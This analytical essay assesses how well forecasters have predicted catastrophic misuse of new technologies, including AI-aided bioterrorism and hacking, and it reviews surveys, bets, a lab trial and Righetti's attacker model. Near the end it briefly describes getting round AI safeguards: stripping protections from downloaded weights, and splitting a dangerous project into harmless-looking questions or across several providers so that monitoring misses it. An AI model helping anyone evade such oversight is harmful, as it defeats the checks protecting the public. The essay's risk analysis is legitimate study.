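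Many of the answers may not have been real estimates, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Respondents chose a figure from 50 to 59 percent about three times as often as one from 40 to 49 or from 60 to 69.

In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress made a similar forecast, and hundreds of news reports led with it. *World at Risk* (Graham, Talent and Allison, 2008) warned that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction "somewhere in the world by the end of 2013". The commission's chairman, former senator Bob Graham, told the Senate that such a weapon meant a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological one (*Statement of Senator Bob Graham*).

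The forecast set no minimum number of deaths. By Castro-Delgado and colleagues' count, terrorists were already using toxic chemicals about seven times a year on average, so if any such attack counted, the forecast was almost certain to come true. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but they hurt nobody. Most people who read the commission's warning surely had something much worse in mind, and no attack on that scale took place.

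The opening condition also made the forecast hard to prove wrong, because if no attack came, the commission could say that governments had heeded the warning. However, it repeated the sentence in a progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*, and again in January 2010 (Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010), so it evidently did not think governments had done enough by then.

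The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objected that in more than 100 pages the commission never explained how it had arrived at "more likely than not". The commission called its assessment unanimous, yet one of its nine members, Henry Sokolski, criticised the forecast, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. Another member, Graham Allison, had answered Lugar's survey. The two forecasts covered overlapping years and drew on overlapping groups of people, so they are not fully independent tests.

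### What one outcome can show

Five years without the event cannot refute a forecast of just over 50 percent, which allows for the event not happening nearly half the time, but they are weak evidence against it. If a sceptic had put the risk at 5 percent, the chance of five years without the event would have been 95 percent by the sceptic's estimate and about 50 percent by the commission's, a ratio of 1.9. Someone who had found the two estimates equally believable should now think the sceptic's is about twice as likely to be right. If there were five independent forecasts of this kind and none of the predicted events happened, the ratio would be 1.9⁵, or about 25 to 1.

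A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent. Four of the 79 experts who answered Lugar's ten-year nuclear question said that an attack was certain, and they were wrong. The outcome did not prove the group as a whole wrong, because if the combined risk really was 70 percent, a decade without an attack still had a 30 percent chance.

A second quiet decade is stronger evidence, because at the same level of risk the chance of two in a row was only 9 percent. Lugar's experts made no forecast beyond ten years, but the record since 2005 suggests that the combined risk was lower than they thought. For nuclear attacks alone, even twenty years is too short to test their estimate. On average they put the chance of a nuclear attack within five years at 16.4 percent, and at that rate there is a 49 percent chance of no attack in twenty years.

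Booker and colleagues judge the experts more harshly. They write that good predictors would mostly have answered below 10 percent, but this assumes that an attack must have been unlikely because it did not happen. In their own illustrative calculation, taking the years without an attack into account lowered the experts' average probability of a nuclear attack within five years only from 16.4 to 12.8 percent.

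Forecasts of a number are easier to check. Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea did, testing its first bomb in 2006. Of the 63 people who gave a twenty-year figure, only three expected fewer than two. Nearly all the experts were therefore too pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, which is better evidence of bias than the absence of attacks is.

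### A biological disaster by 2020

In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. According to the terms quoted in Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, "bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack, and casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not indirect deaths. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017, with a stake of $400 to go to charity.

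Pinker argued that the odds are against any extreme event that has never happened before, and that few people want senseless destruction and even fewer of them have the skill to engineer a germ. He also thought the public rewards gloomy forecasters because they seem responsible, and regards optimists as complacent. Rees replied that a long run of good years can make people overconfident, because rare extreme events account for most of the risk.

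COVID-19 easily passed a million casualties within the time limit, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. Rees wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it jumped from animals to people outside one. Most experts favoured a natural origin when the bet fell due in January 2021, but the two men agreed to wait for better evidence. In a joint article that June, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), they wrote that the bet might never be settled. The virus's origin was still an open question in September 2026, when the economist Alex Tabarrok described a laboratory leak as "plausible, though unproven" in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026).

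Whoever wins, the bet gives little support to forecasts of misuse. Rees could win only because he had included accidents, and Pinker would have won a bet on bioterror alone.

In 2016, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 15 percent chance that someone would report the theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States by 2020. Nobody did, which was the more likely outcome under that forecast.

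### Misuse of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage and colleagues published in February 2018, considered technologies that already existed or were "plausible in the next 5 years". It gave no probabilities, so nobody can score it. As a list of plausible dangers, it can be faulted only for leaving out something important or including things that never happened. Its main scenarios can still be compared with what happened in those five years and afterwards.

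| Scenario | By February 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake video and audio | Sexual deepfakes; a suspected voice fraud; a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering | Large frauds, such as the one against Arup |
| Automated surveillance of dissidents | In use in China | Sold or built more widely, as in Mali |
| Personalised deception by software | Little public evidence | Thousands of AI characters on dating apps |
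| Largely automated hacking | No known case | Criminal and state campaigns from 2025 |
| Terrorists using autonomous drones or robots | People steered the drones | No well-documented mass-casualty attack |

Brundage and colleagues were right about fakes and surveillance, but these were easier to predict because both had begun before they wrote. Automated hacking arrived about two and a half years after their five-year forecast period ended. The physical attacks they imagined, such as a cleaning robot carrying a bomb into a ministry, have barely appeared. Most of their scenarios involved a separate tool for each crime. They did not describe anything quite like ChatGPT, a single product that scammers, hackers and propagandists could all use from the day it was released.

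### AI and the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) on the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3 percent.

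The institute then asked how that would change if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In that case, the experts' median rose to 1.5 percent, and superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts also thought precautions could undo most of the added risk. Their median was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but it fell to 0.4 percent if companies also protected their models from misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

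Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than they had forecast.

By the experts' own estimates, the risk should then have been about 1.5 percent. But when the institute surveyed 77 other people some months later, their median estimate was still 0.3 percent, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. Since the two groups were different, nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. The second group may have thought the test mattered less, or people may overstate how much a future result would alarm them.

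The experts' estimate of 0.3 percent is lower than a simple base rate. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.9 percent a year if there has been no human-caused epidemic of that size since 1973, and 2.8 percent if COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Lugar's group, by contrast, gave estimates above the base rate on three of its four questions.

The outcome in 2028 will not show which forecast was right, because a year without such an epidemic is very likely under both. The chance is 99.7 percent at the lower risk and 98.5 percent at the higher one. By the rule of three, it would take about 200 years without one to rule out an annual risk of 1.5 percent.

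The institute's second survey included forecasts that could be checked against the results of a trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

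| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. The results correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. With numbers that small, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it rules out anything close to 27 percent. Newer models may help more. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

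### Forecasts of AI progress

The virology test was one of many cases in which forecasters underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

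The largest miss was in mathematics. More than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey in December 2024, and their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

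Forecasts of AI's practical abilities were more accurate. Most people on the panel Todd joined expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person three hours. It reached that level in April. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment or national income so far.

Other forecasts did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, for example, the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill and the benchmark in the group most directly relevant to misuse, where forecasters underestimated the result by 20 percentage points.

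### Whether the errors follow a pattern

Experts appear to have overestimated the risk of rare catastrophes and underestimated AI, but the overestimate is much harder to establish. If experts give a catastrophe a 20 percent chance and are exactly right, it will still usually not happen, and their forecast will look too high. Testing them properly would mean collecting many events to which they gave 20 percent and checking whether about one in five occurred. There are far too few forecasts of catastrophic misuse to do that.

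The clearest sign of excessive fear is the forecast number of new nuclear states, and the people who made that forecast had a cause to promote. Lugar had helped write the main American law for securing Soviet weapons, and he wanted his survey to draw attention to the problem. Seventy-nine percent of the experts who answered his question about spending to stop the spread of such weapons thought their own country spent too little, and none thought it spent too much. They may have been sincere, but people who work on a danger are more likely than others to think it is large.

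Forecasts of more ordinary misuse have been both too high and too low. Denning and Baugh expected criminals' use of encryption to grow much sooner than it did, while Young and Yung's critics underestimated ransomware.

The evidence that people underestimated AI is stronger, because forecasts of test scores can be checked clearly and can be too high or too low. But the misses are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. This helped make his forecasts too low in both mathematics and programming. If progress had slowed, both forecasts might have been too high.

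The laboratory trial also suggests that whether people's forecasts are too low or too high depends on what they are forecasting. They underestimated what AI could do on a test and overestimated what novices could do with its help. No group was reliably the most accurate. The superforecasters came closest on the trial but were among the least accurate on AI progress.

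## What these rates can and cannot say about AI misuse

Most forecasts of an AI-aided epidemic give one probability for a long chain of events, which makes it hard to see where forecasters disagree. In 2025 Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, split one such chain into steps. In his scenario, one to five people make and release a virus, and the epidemic kills more than 10,000 people. He left out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and germs like anthrax that do not spread between people, so the total risk of a biological attack is higher than his figures.

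### A model of lone attackers

Righetti begins with the number of people who could afford the equipment and groups them by education. The graduates in the table have a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He multiplies the size of each group by the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, by the share of those who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, and by the rate at which such people would try. The products are the table's rows for expected attacks.

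| | Biologists with doctorates | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would get past the obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| **Expected attacks in 1,000 years** | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Could make the virus with AI help | 40% | 11% | 1% |
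| Would try with AI help, per million | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| **Expected attacks in 1,000 years with AI help** | 11.7 | 34.3 | 10.4 |

Without AI help, the three groups together carry out about eight attacks in 1,000 years. Righetti puts the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic at 20 percent, so the chance of an epidemic from such an attack is about 0.16 percent a year. His published figure, from simulations that vary every input, is 0.15 percent.

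For the AI rows, he assumes that a model can coach an extra ten in every hundred graduates through making an influenza virus within three months and help them write an attack plan that expert judges find satisfactory. He also doubles the rate of attempts for everyone without a doctorate, because more people might try if they expected to succeed. The total rises to about 56 attacks in 1,000 years, and the chance of an epidemic to about 1.1 percent a year, close to his published 1.05 percent.

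Most of the added risk comes from graduates. Biologists with doctorates account for three-quarters of the expected attacks without AI, but only about a fifth with it. Nearly half of the increase depends on the assumption about willingness, since without it the chance would reach only 0.7 percent. Help with planning adds nothing to the result because Righetti leaves the share who get past the obstacles unchanged, reasoning that better plans would roughly make up for the newcomers' lower ability.

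The row on practical obstacles in his summary table is mislabeled. It gives 67 percent for biologists and 33 percent for everyone else as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that biologists fail twice as often. The body of the study instead gives 65 and 26 percent as success rates, on the grounds that biologists have more believable reasons for their work. The arithmetic also supports reading the figures as success rates. Without AI, both readings give between 0.16 and 0.18 percent, but with AI the success reading gives 1.1 percent and the other gives 2.7.

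Righetti also gives two different success rates for novices, and this inconsistency is harder to resolve. He writes that he raised the rate to 50 percent, because people who can make a virus are probably capable in other ways too, but his table has 26 percent. Using 50 percent would nearly double the result with AI, to about 2 percent a year.

### Which inputs come from history

Righetti estimated the number of people in each group by scaling up American statistics on degrees and wealth to the whole world. The figures for practical obstacles come partly from records of past plots. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals who wanted biological agents, ten of 48 succeeded. He compared these rates with those for assassinations, robberies and lone attackers who gave away their plans,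 then used his judgement to choose a figure.

History is a weaker guide to how many people would try. Righetti estimates that about two science graduates in the past 30 years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, a rate of 0.01 per million people a year. Americans have tried to kill their president at about ten times that rate. Righetti's figure for graduates, 0.03, is between these two rates.

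Public records probably miss many people who consider an attack. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If the records for epidemic weapons were equally incomplete, his estimate of the risk would be about thirty times too low.

The remaining two inputs are mostly judgement. Experts disagreed widely about how many people could make a virus, and the 20 percent figure for spread comes largely from private conversations. It multiplies a 40 percent chance that a known design could cause an epidemic, a 50 percent chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80 percent chance that it then spreads. The result is 16 percent, which he rounds up to 20.

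The trial of 153 novices, whose results came out after Righetti's study, provides some direct evidence on laboratory skill. The group with AI did no better than the group with only the internet, which would be unlikely if AI had added ten percentage points. The tasks differed from the ones he describes, but the models of summer 2025 had probably not reached the level he assumes. The trial cannot show whether the models of late 2026 have reached it.

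Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates.

| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The ranges in brackets are meant to contain the true value with 90 percent probability. The reviewers read his reasoning first and filled in his model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. On some inputs, two reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

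The historical record cannot settle the matter either. If lone attackers make eight attacks per 1,000 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 53 years since 1973 was about two in three. Even at the higher rate with AI help, a decade without an attack would be slightly more likely than not.

Righetti uses history to estimate how many people attempt attacks and how often they fail. He never asks how long earlier technologies took to become weapons. Applying the lags from the seven histories to AI is a different kind of inference and needs more assumptions.

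### How the choice of cases distorts the record

People have used six of the seven technologies for harm, but this does not show that most technologies end up as weapons. Dynamite and poison gas are on the list because people did so much harm with them. A fairer test would use a list compiled for another purpose.

To explain long-run growth, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies in their book *Economic Transformations* (2005). The list runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. It includes the aeroplane, biotechnology, the computer and the internet, but not dynamite, chlorine, radio or cryptography.

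Armies have used most of the 24 technologies. They made weapons from bronze and iron and moved troops by railway. So a forecaster using this list, too, would expect governments to use AI in war.

Private attackers have caused mass casualties with far fewer of these technologies. In 1931, about a century after the first passenger railways, a Hungarian named Szilveszter Matuska blew up a viaduct under an express train at Biatorbágy, killing 22 people and injuring more than a hundred. Motor vehicles had been on sale for well over a century when a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in 2016 and killed 86 people. Criminals use computers and the internet constantly, but mostly to steal. There is no known attack using nanotechnology.

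The list therefore suggests that private groups use only some technologies for mass killing, and sometimes start very late. It does not give a typical lag, because several of the 24 technologies, such as lean production (running factories with little stock), have no obvious hostile use. Electricity powers the tools used in most modern crime, but people don't usually call those crimes a misuse of electricity. Generative AI is similarly broad, and people may stop thinking its role in a crime is worth recording.

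This list is also biased toward misuse. Lipsey and his colleagues chose technologies that transformed economies, and criminals get more chances to misuse something that many people own. A random sample of patents would probably show much less misuse.

These rates depend as much on where historians look for attacks as on which technologies they study. Histories of terrorism can leave out attacks by ordinary criminals. In December 1875, for example, a time bomb exploded on the quay at Bremerhaven, Germany, and killed about 80 people. A swindler named Alexander Keith had made it with dynamite, intending to sink a passenger ship and collect the insurance on his cargo (Ann Larabee, *The Dynamite Fiend*, 2005).

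Counting the Bremerhaven bombing shortens dynamite's lag before its first hostile use by a non-state actor from 12 years to eight, and its lag before the first mass-casualty attack from 43 years to eight. This one overlooked crime refutes the claim, which the record would otherwise have seemed to support, that private groups had always needed at least four decades to kill on that scale with a new technology.

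Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* avoids choosing cases by their outcomes. He took a general timeline of inventions and picked out those that people at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so he applied the Jeffreys prior, which gives a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) that the next such invention will end humanity after n have not. He was studying whether AI more capable than people will cause human extinction, but the method would also work for misuse.

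His answer for the 50 years after such an invention ranges from 0.6 percent, if the formula uses about 80 frightening inventions, to 6.3 percent, if it uses about seven. Choosing cases without regard to what happened removes one bias, but he still had to decide which inventions would have looked dangerous and which were different enough to count separately.

### Which reference class AI belongs to

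Any event belongs to many reference classes. The chance that a fifty-year-old man will die this year depends on whether we count him among all men his age, smokers or marathon runners, and he may be all three. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that no leading account of probability avoids this problem. He concludes that probabilities are always relative to some stated condition.

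AI fits several classes of technology with very different records of misuse. As a way of communicating, it resembles radio, which non-state actors used for harm three years after it became generally available, and cryptography, which they used for harm after 15 years. As a cheap product that anyone can buy, it resembles consumer drones, which were used for harm after three years, and dynamite, after eight. As a tool for laboratory research, it resembles biotechnology, where there has been no known attack using an engineered organism after 51 years.

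For fraud and hacking, the choice of reference class no longer matters, because criminals were already misusing ChatGPT within about a month of its release. It still matters for harms that have not happened, where the classes differ most. A forecaster could cite Bremerhaven to predict an AI-aided massacre soon, or chlorine to predict a long wait.

Freitas-Groff shows how much an estimate can depend on the comparison chosen. These are his average estimates, for each comparison, of the chance of extinction in the first 50 years of superhuman AI.

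| Reference class | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| New species much more capable than the others | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, supernovae and other known threats | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. Critics of this method complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other with its own favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low figure. Someone who gives a high figure, for instance, is probably thinking of what humans did to other large animals.

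His reply is a good defence of using several classes and showing the results, but it is little help to a forecaster who needs one number, because weighting the classes again requires judgement.

### Why seven cases count for less than seven

Statistical methods usually assume that cases are independent, but the seven histories overlap. The First World War led armies to use both poison gas and large bomber fleets. Aum Shinrikyo appears in the histories of nerve agents, germs and encryption. Attackers also combine technologies, as when Islamic State put explosives on drones.

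If any two cases have a correlation of ρ, on average, then n cases give about as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for the misuse of technologies. If it were 0.3, seven cases would be worth 2.5 independent ones, and a hundred would be worth only about 3.3. Finding more famous examples would then do little to narrow the range around the median lag, which was already wide when the cases were treated as independent.

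### The argument for starting from history

Forecasters still have reason to consult the past. Steinhardt argues in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that stories about the future are usually too specific to be probable, and that forecasters do better when they start from what has already happened. He counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, which implies about a 2 percent chance of such an event per year. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics. Events that killed 10 percent were about ten times rarer.

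Steinhardt uses these figures to argue that being new is not enough to make a technology dangerous. By his count, none of the many technologies people have invented has directly caused a catastrophe of that size. To justify a higher estimate, a forecaster should show that a technology shares something with the causes of past catastrophes. He thinks AI does, because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in large groups.

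The historical rate implies about a 5 percent chance, over 25 years, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Steinhardt expects AI to add another 10 percentage points, which would include harm from AI acting on its own as well as from misuse. The historical rate gave him a sensible starting point, and he had to explain why he moved away from it, but two-thirds of his final estimate comes from his reasons for expecting AI to add risk.

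History can also be useful without supplying a rate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It finds that many of these lessons do not require the two technologies to be alike, although critics often object that they are too different to compare. This is because the nuclear case can provide concepts and examples of failed policies, and can make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

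Ransomware once lacked a means of payment. A forecaster who knows this can ask what AI-aided attacks still lack, without assuming that AI will follow the same timetable.

### Whether AI breaks the pattern

AI can affect how often other technologies are misused, which a forecaster would miss by treating it as one more case alongside dynamite and radio. Dynamite did not help people make nerve agents, but AI can give advice on chemistry, biology and hacking, so a base rate from the years before people had it may now be too low. If someone used AI to engineer a germ, one attack could end two of the waits at once.

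*Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the strongest version of this argument. The organisation expects AI to speed up science in general, including the invention of new kinds of weapons. It quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Governments took decades to build treaties and norms around chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and they might have less time to do the same for new ones.

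If this is right, a lag in calendar years is a poor guide. But faster science shortens the lag only when people lack the knowledge they need. Private groups were slow to use chlorine and airliners as weapons, although neither required a new discovery. AI might have shortened those lags by suggesting the idea or helping with planning, but it could not have supplied the motive.

The case is stronger where a lack of skill was the obstacle. AI agents now carry out parts of many hacking attacks, so estimates of hacking risk based on data from the early 2020s are out of date.

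Skill and motive also raise the risk more together than the sum of their separate effects. In Righetti's model, if AI raised the share of graduates who could make a virus to about 10 percent and nothing else changed, expected deaths were still fewer than 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year, but no more of them could succeed than today, expected deaths were fewer than 33,000. With both changes, they exceeded 100,000. A forecast based only on what AI can teach may therefore badly underestimate the risk, or overestimate it if hardly anyone wants to learn.

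80,000 Hours thinks terrorists are less likely than governments and large companies to control AI that can invent new weapons. It also expects AI to help defenders, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA and detecting cyberattacks. The net effect could therefore differ between kinds of attack.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) doubt that the evidence justifies much alarm about AI's biological risks. They reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. One, with at most a dozen students, found that chatbots might help, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Two larger studies, with 45 and 100 participants, included such a group and found no statistically significant benefit from chatbots. In the fourth, Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't publish enough detail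 for others to judge the result.

Peppin and colleagues also point out that information is only an early step, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access, well below Righetti's figure of 89,000 able attackers, though both are rough. They found no known case in which someone had used an AI tool designed for biology to cause real harm. They concluded that such harm is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

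Their criticism of the early studies is sound, and the trial of novices later gave it some support. But a small study that finds no significant benefit may have been too small to detect one. Those studies also used chatbots from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which later models such as o3 have surpassed. The weak evidence of danger in 2025 therefore does little to show that models in late 2026 are safe, and assessing that would require repeating the trials with current models.

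Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) take a broader view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Kapoor and Bommasani also worked on the paper by Peppin and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its abilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

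The Royal Navy's slowness to make full use of aircraft carriers gives their argument some support. A large terrorist group also has to train members, keep secrets and manage quarrels, whereas a lone swindler can adopt a new tool without persuading anyone else. This may be one reason criminals started using ChatGPT quickly, while organised terrorist groups were slower.

The difference between checkable and open-ended tasks supports the same conclusion. A hacker can see at once whether a stolen password works, so an AI agent can keep trying until it succeeds. Someone planning a biological attack cannot test the whole plan safely, and may not learn about a mistake until the attack fails. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, hacking should keep changing faster than biological terrorism, even if both kinds of attacker have the same models. They call society's ability to withstand attacks the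 most neglected defence against AI risks.

### Models that a company can withdraw

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can watch how people use it, refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model from everyone at once. Sellers of the seven technologies had less control over ordinary buyers. Nobel, for example, could not see what a customer did with a stick of dynamite or take it back. The lags for those technologies may therefore be shorter than the lag for a closely watched model.

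That control ends when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has downloaded them can run a copy in private, remove its protections and pass it on. Such a model is much closer to PGP, because neither can be recalled after release.

Vermeer draws a related distinction when he compares AI with earlier technologies. He thinks international controls like those on nuclear technology may suit a dangerous kind of AI if it needs large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests looking to the governance of genetic engineering, and warns against copying governments' approach to encryption.

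Misuse of a hosted model can still go unnoticed, because a user can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions or divide it among several companies. Closing an account does not always stop the work either, because the user may switch to another model, as happened with Mali's surveillance system.

Forecasters can allow for this by recording two dates of general availability for each dangerous ability. The first is when a company offers it through its own computers, and the second is when anyone can download a model that has it. In the months or years between the two dates, companies can still find and stop misuse, and everyone else can prepare for when companies no longer can.
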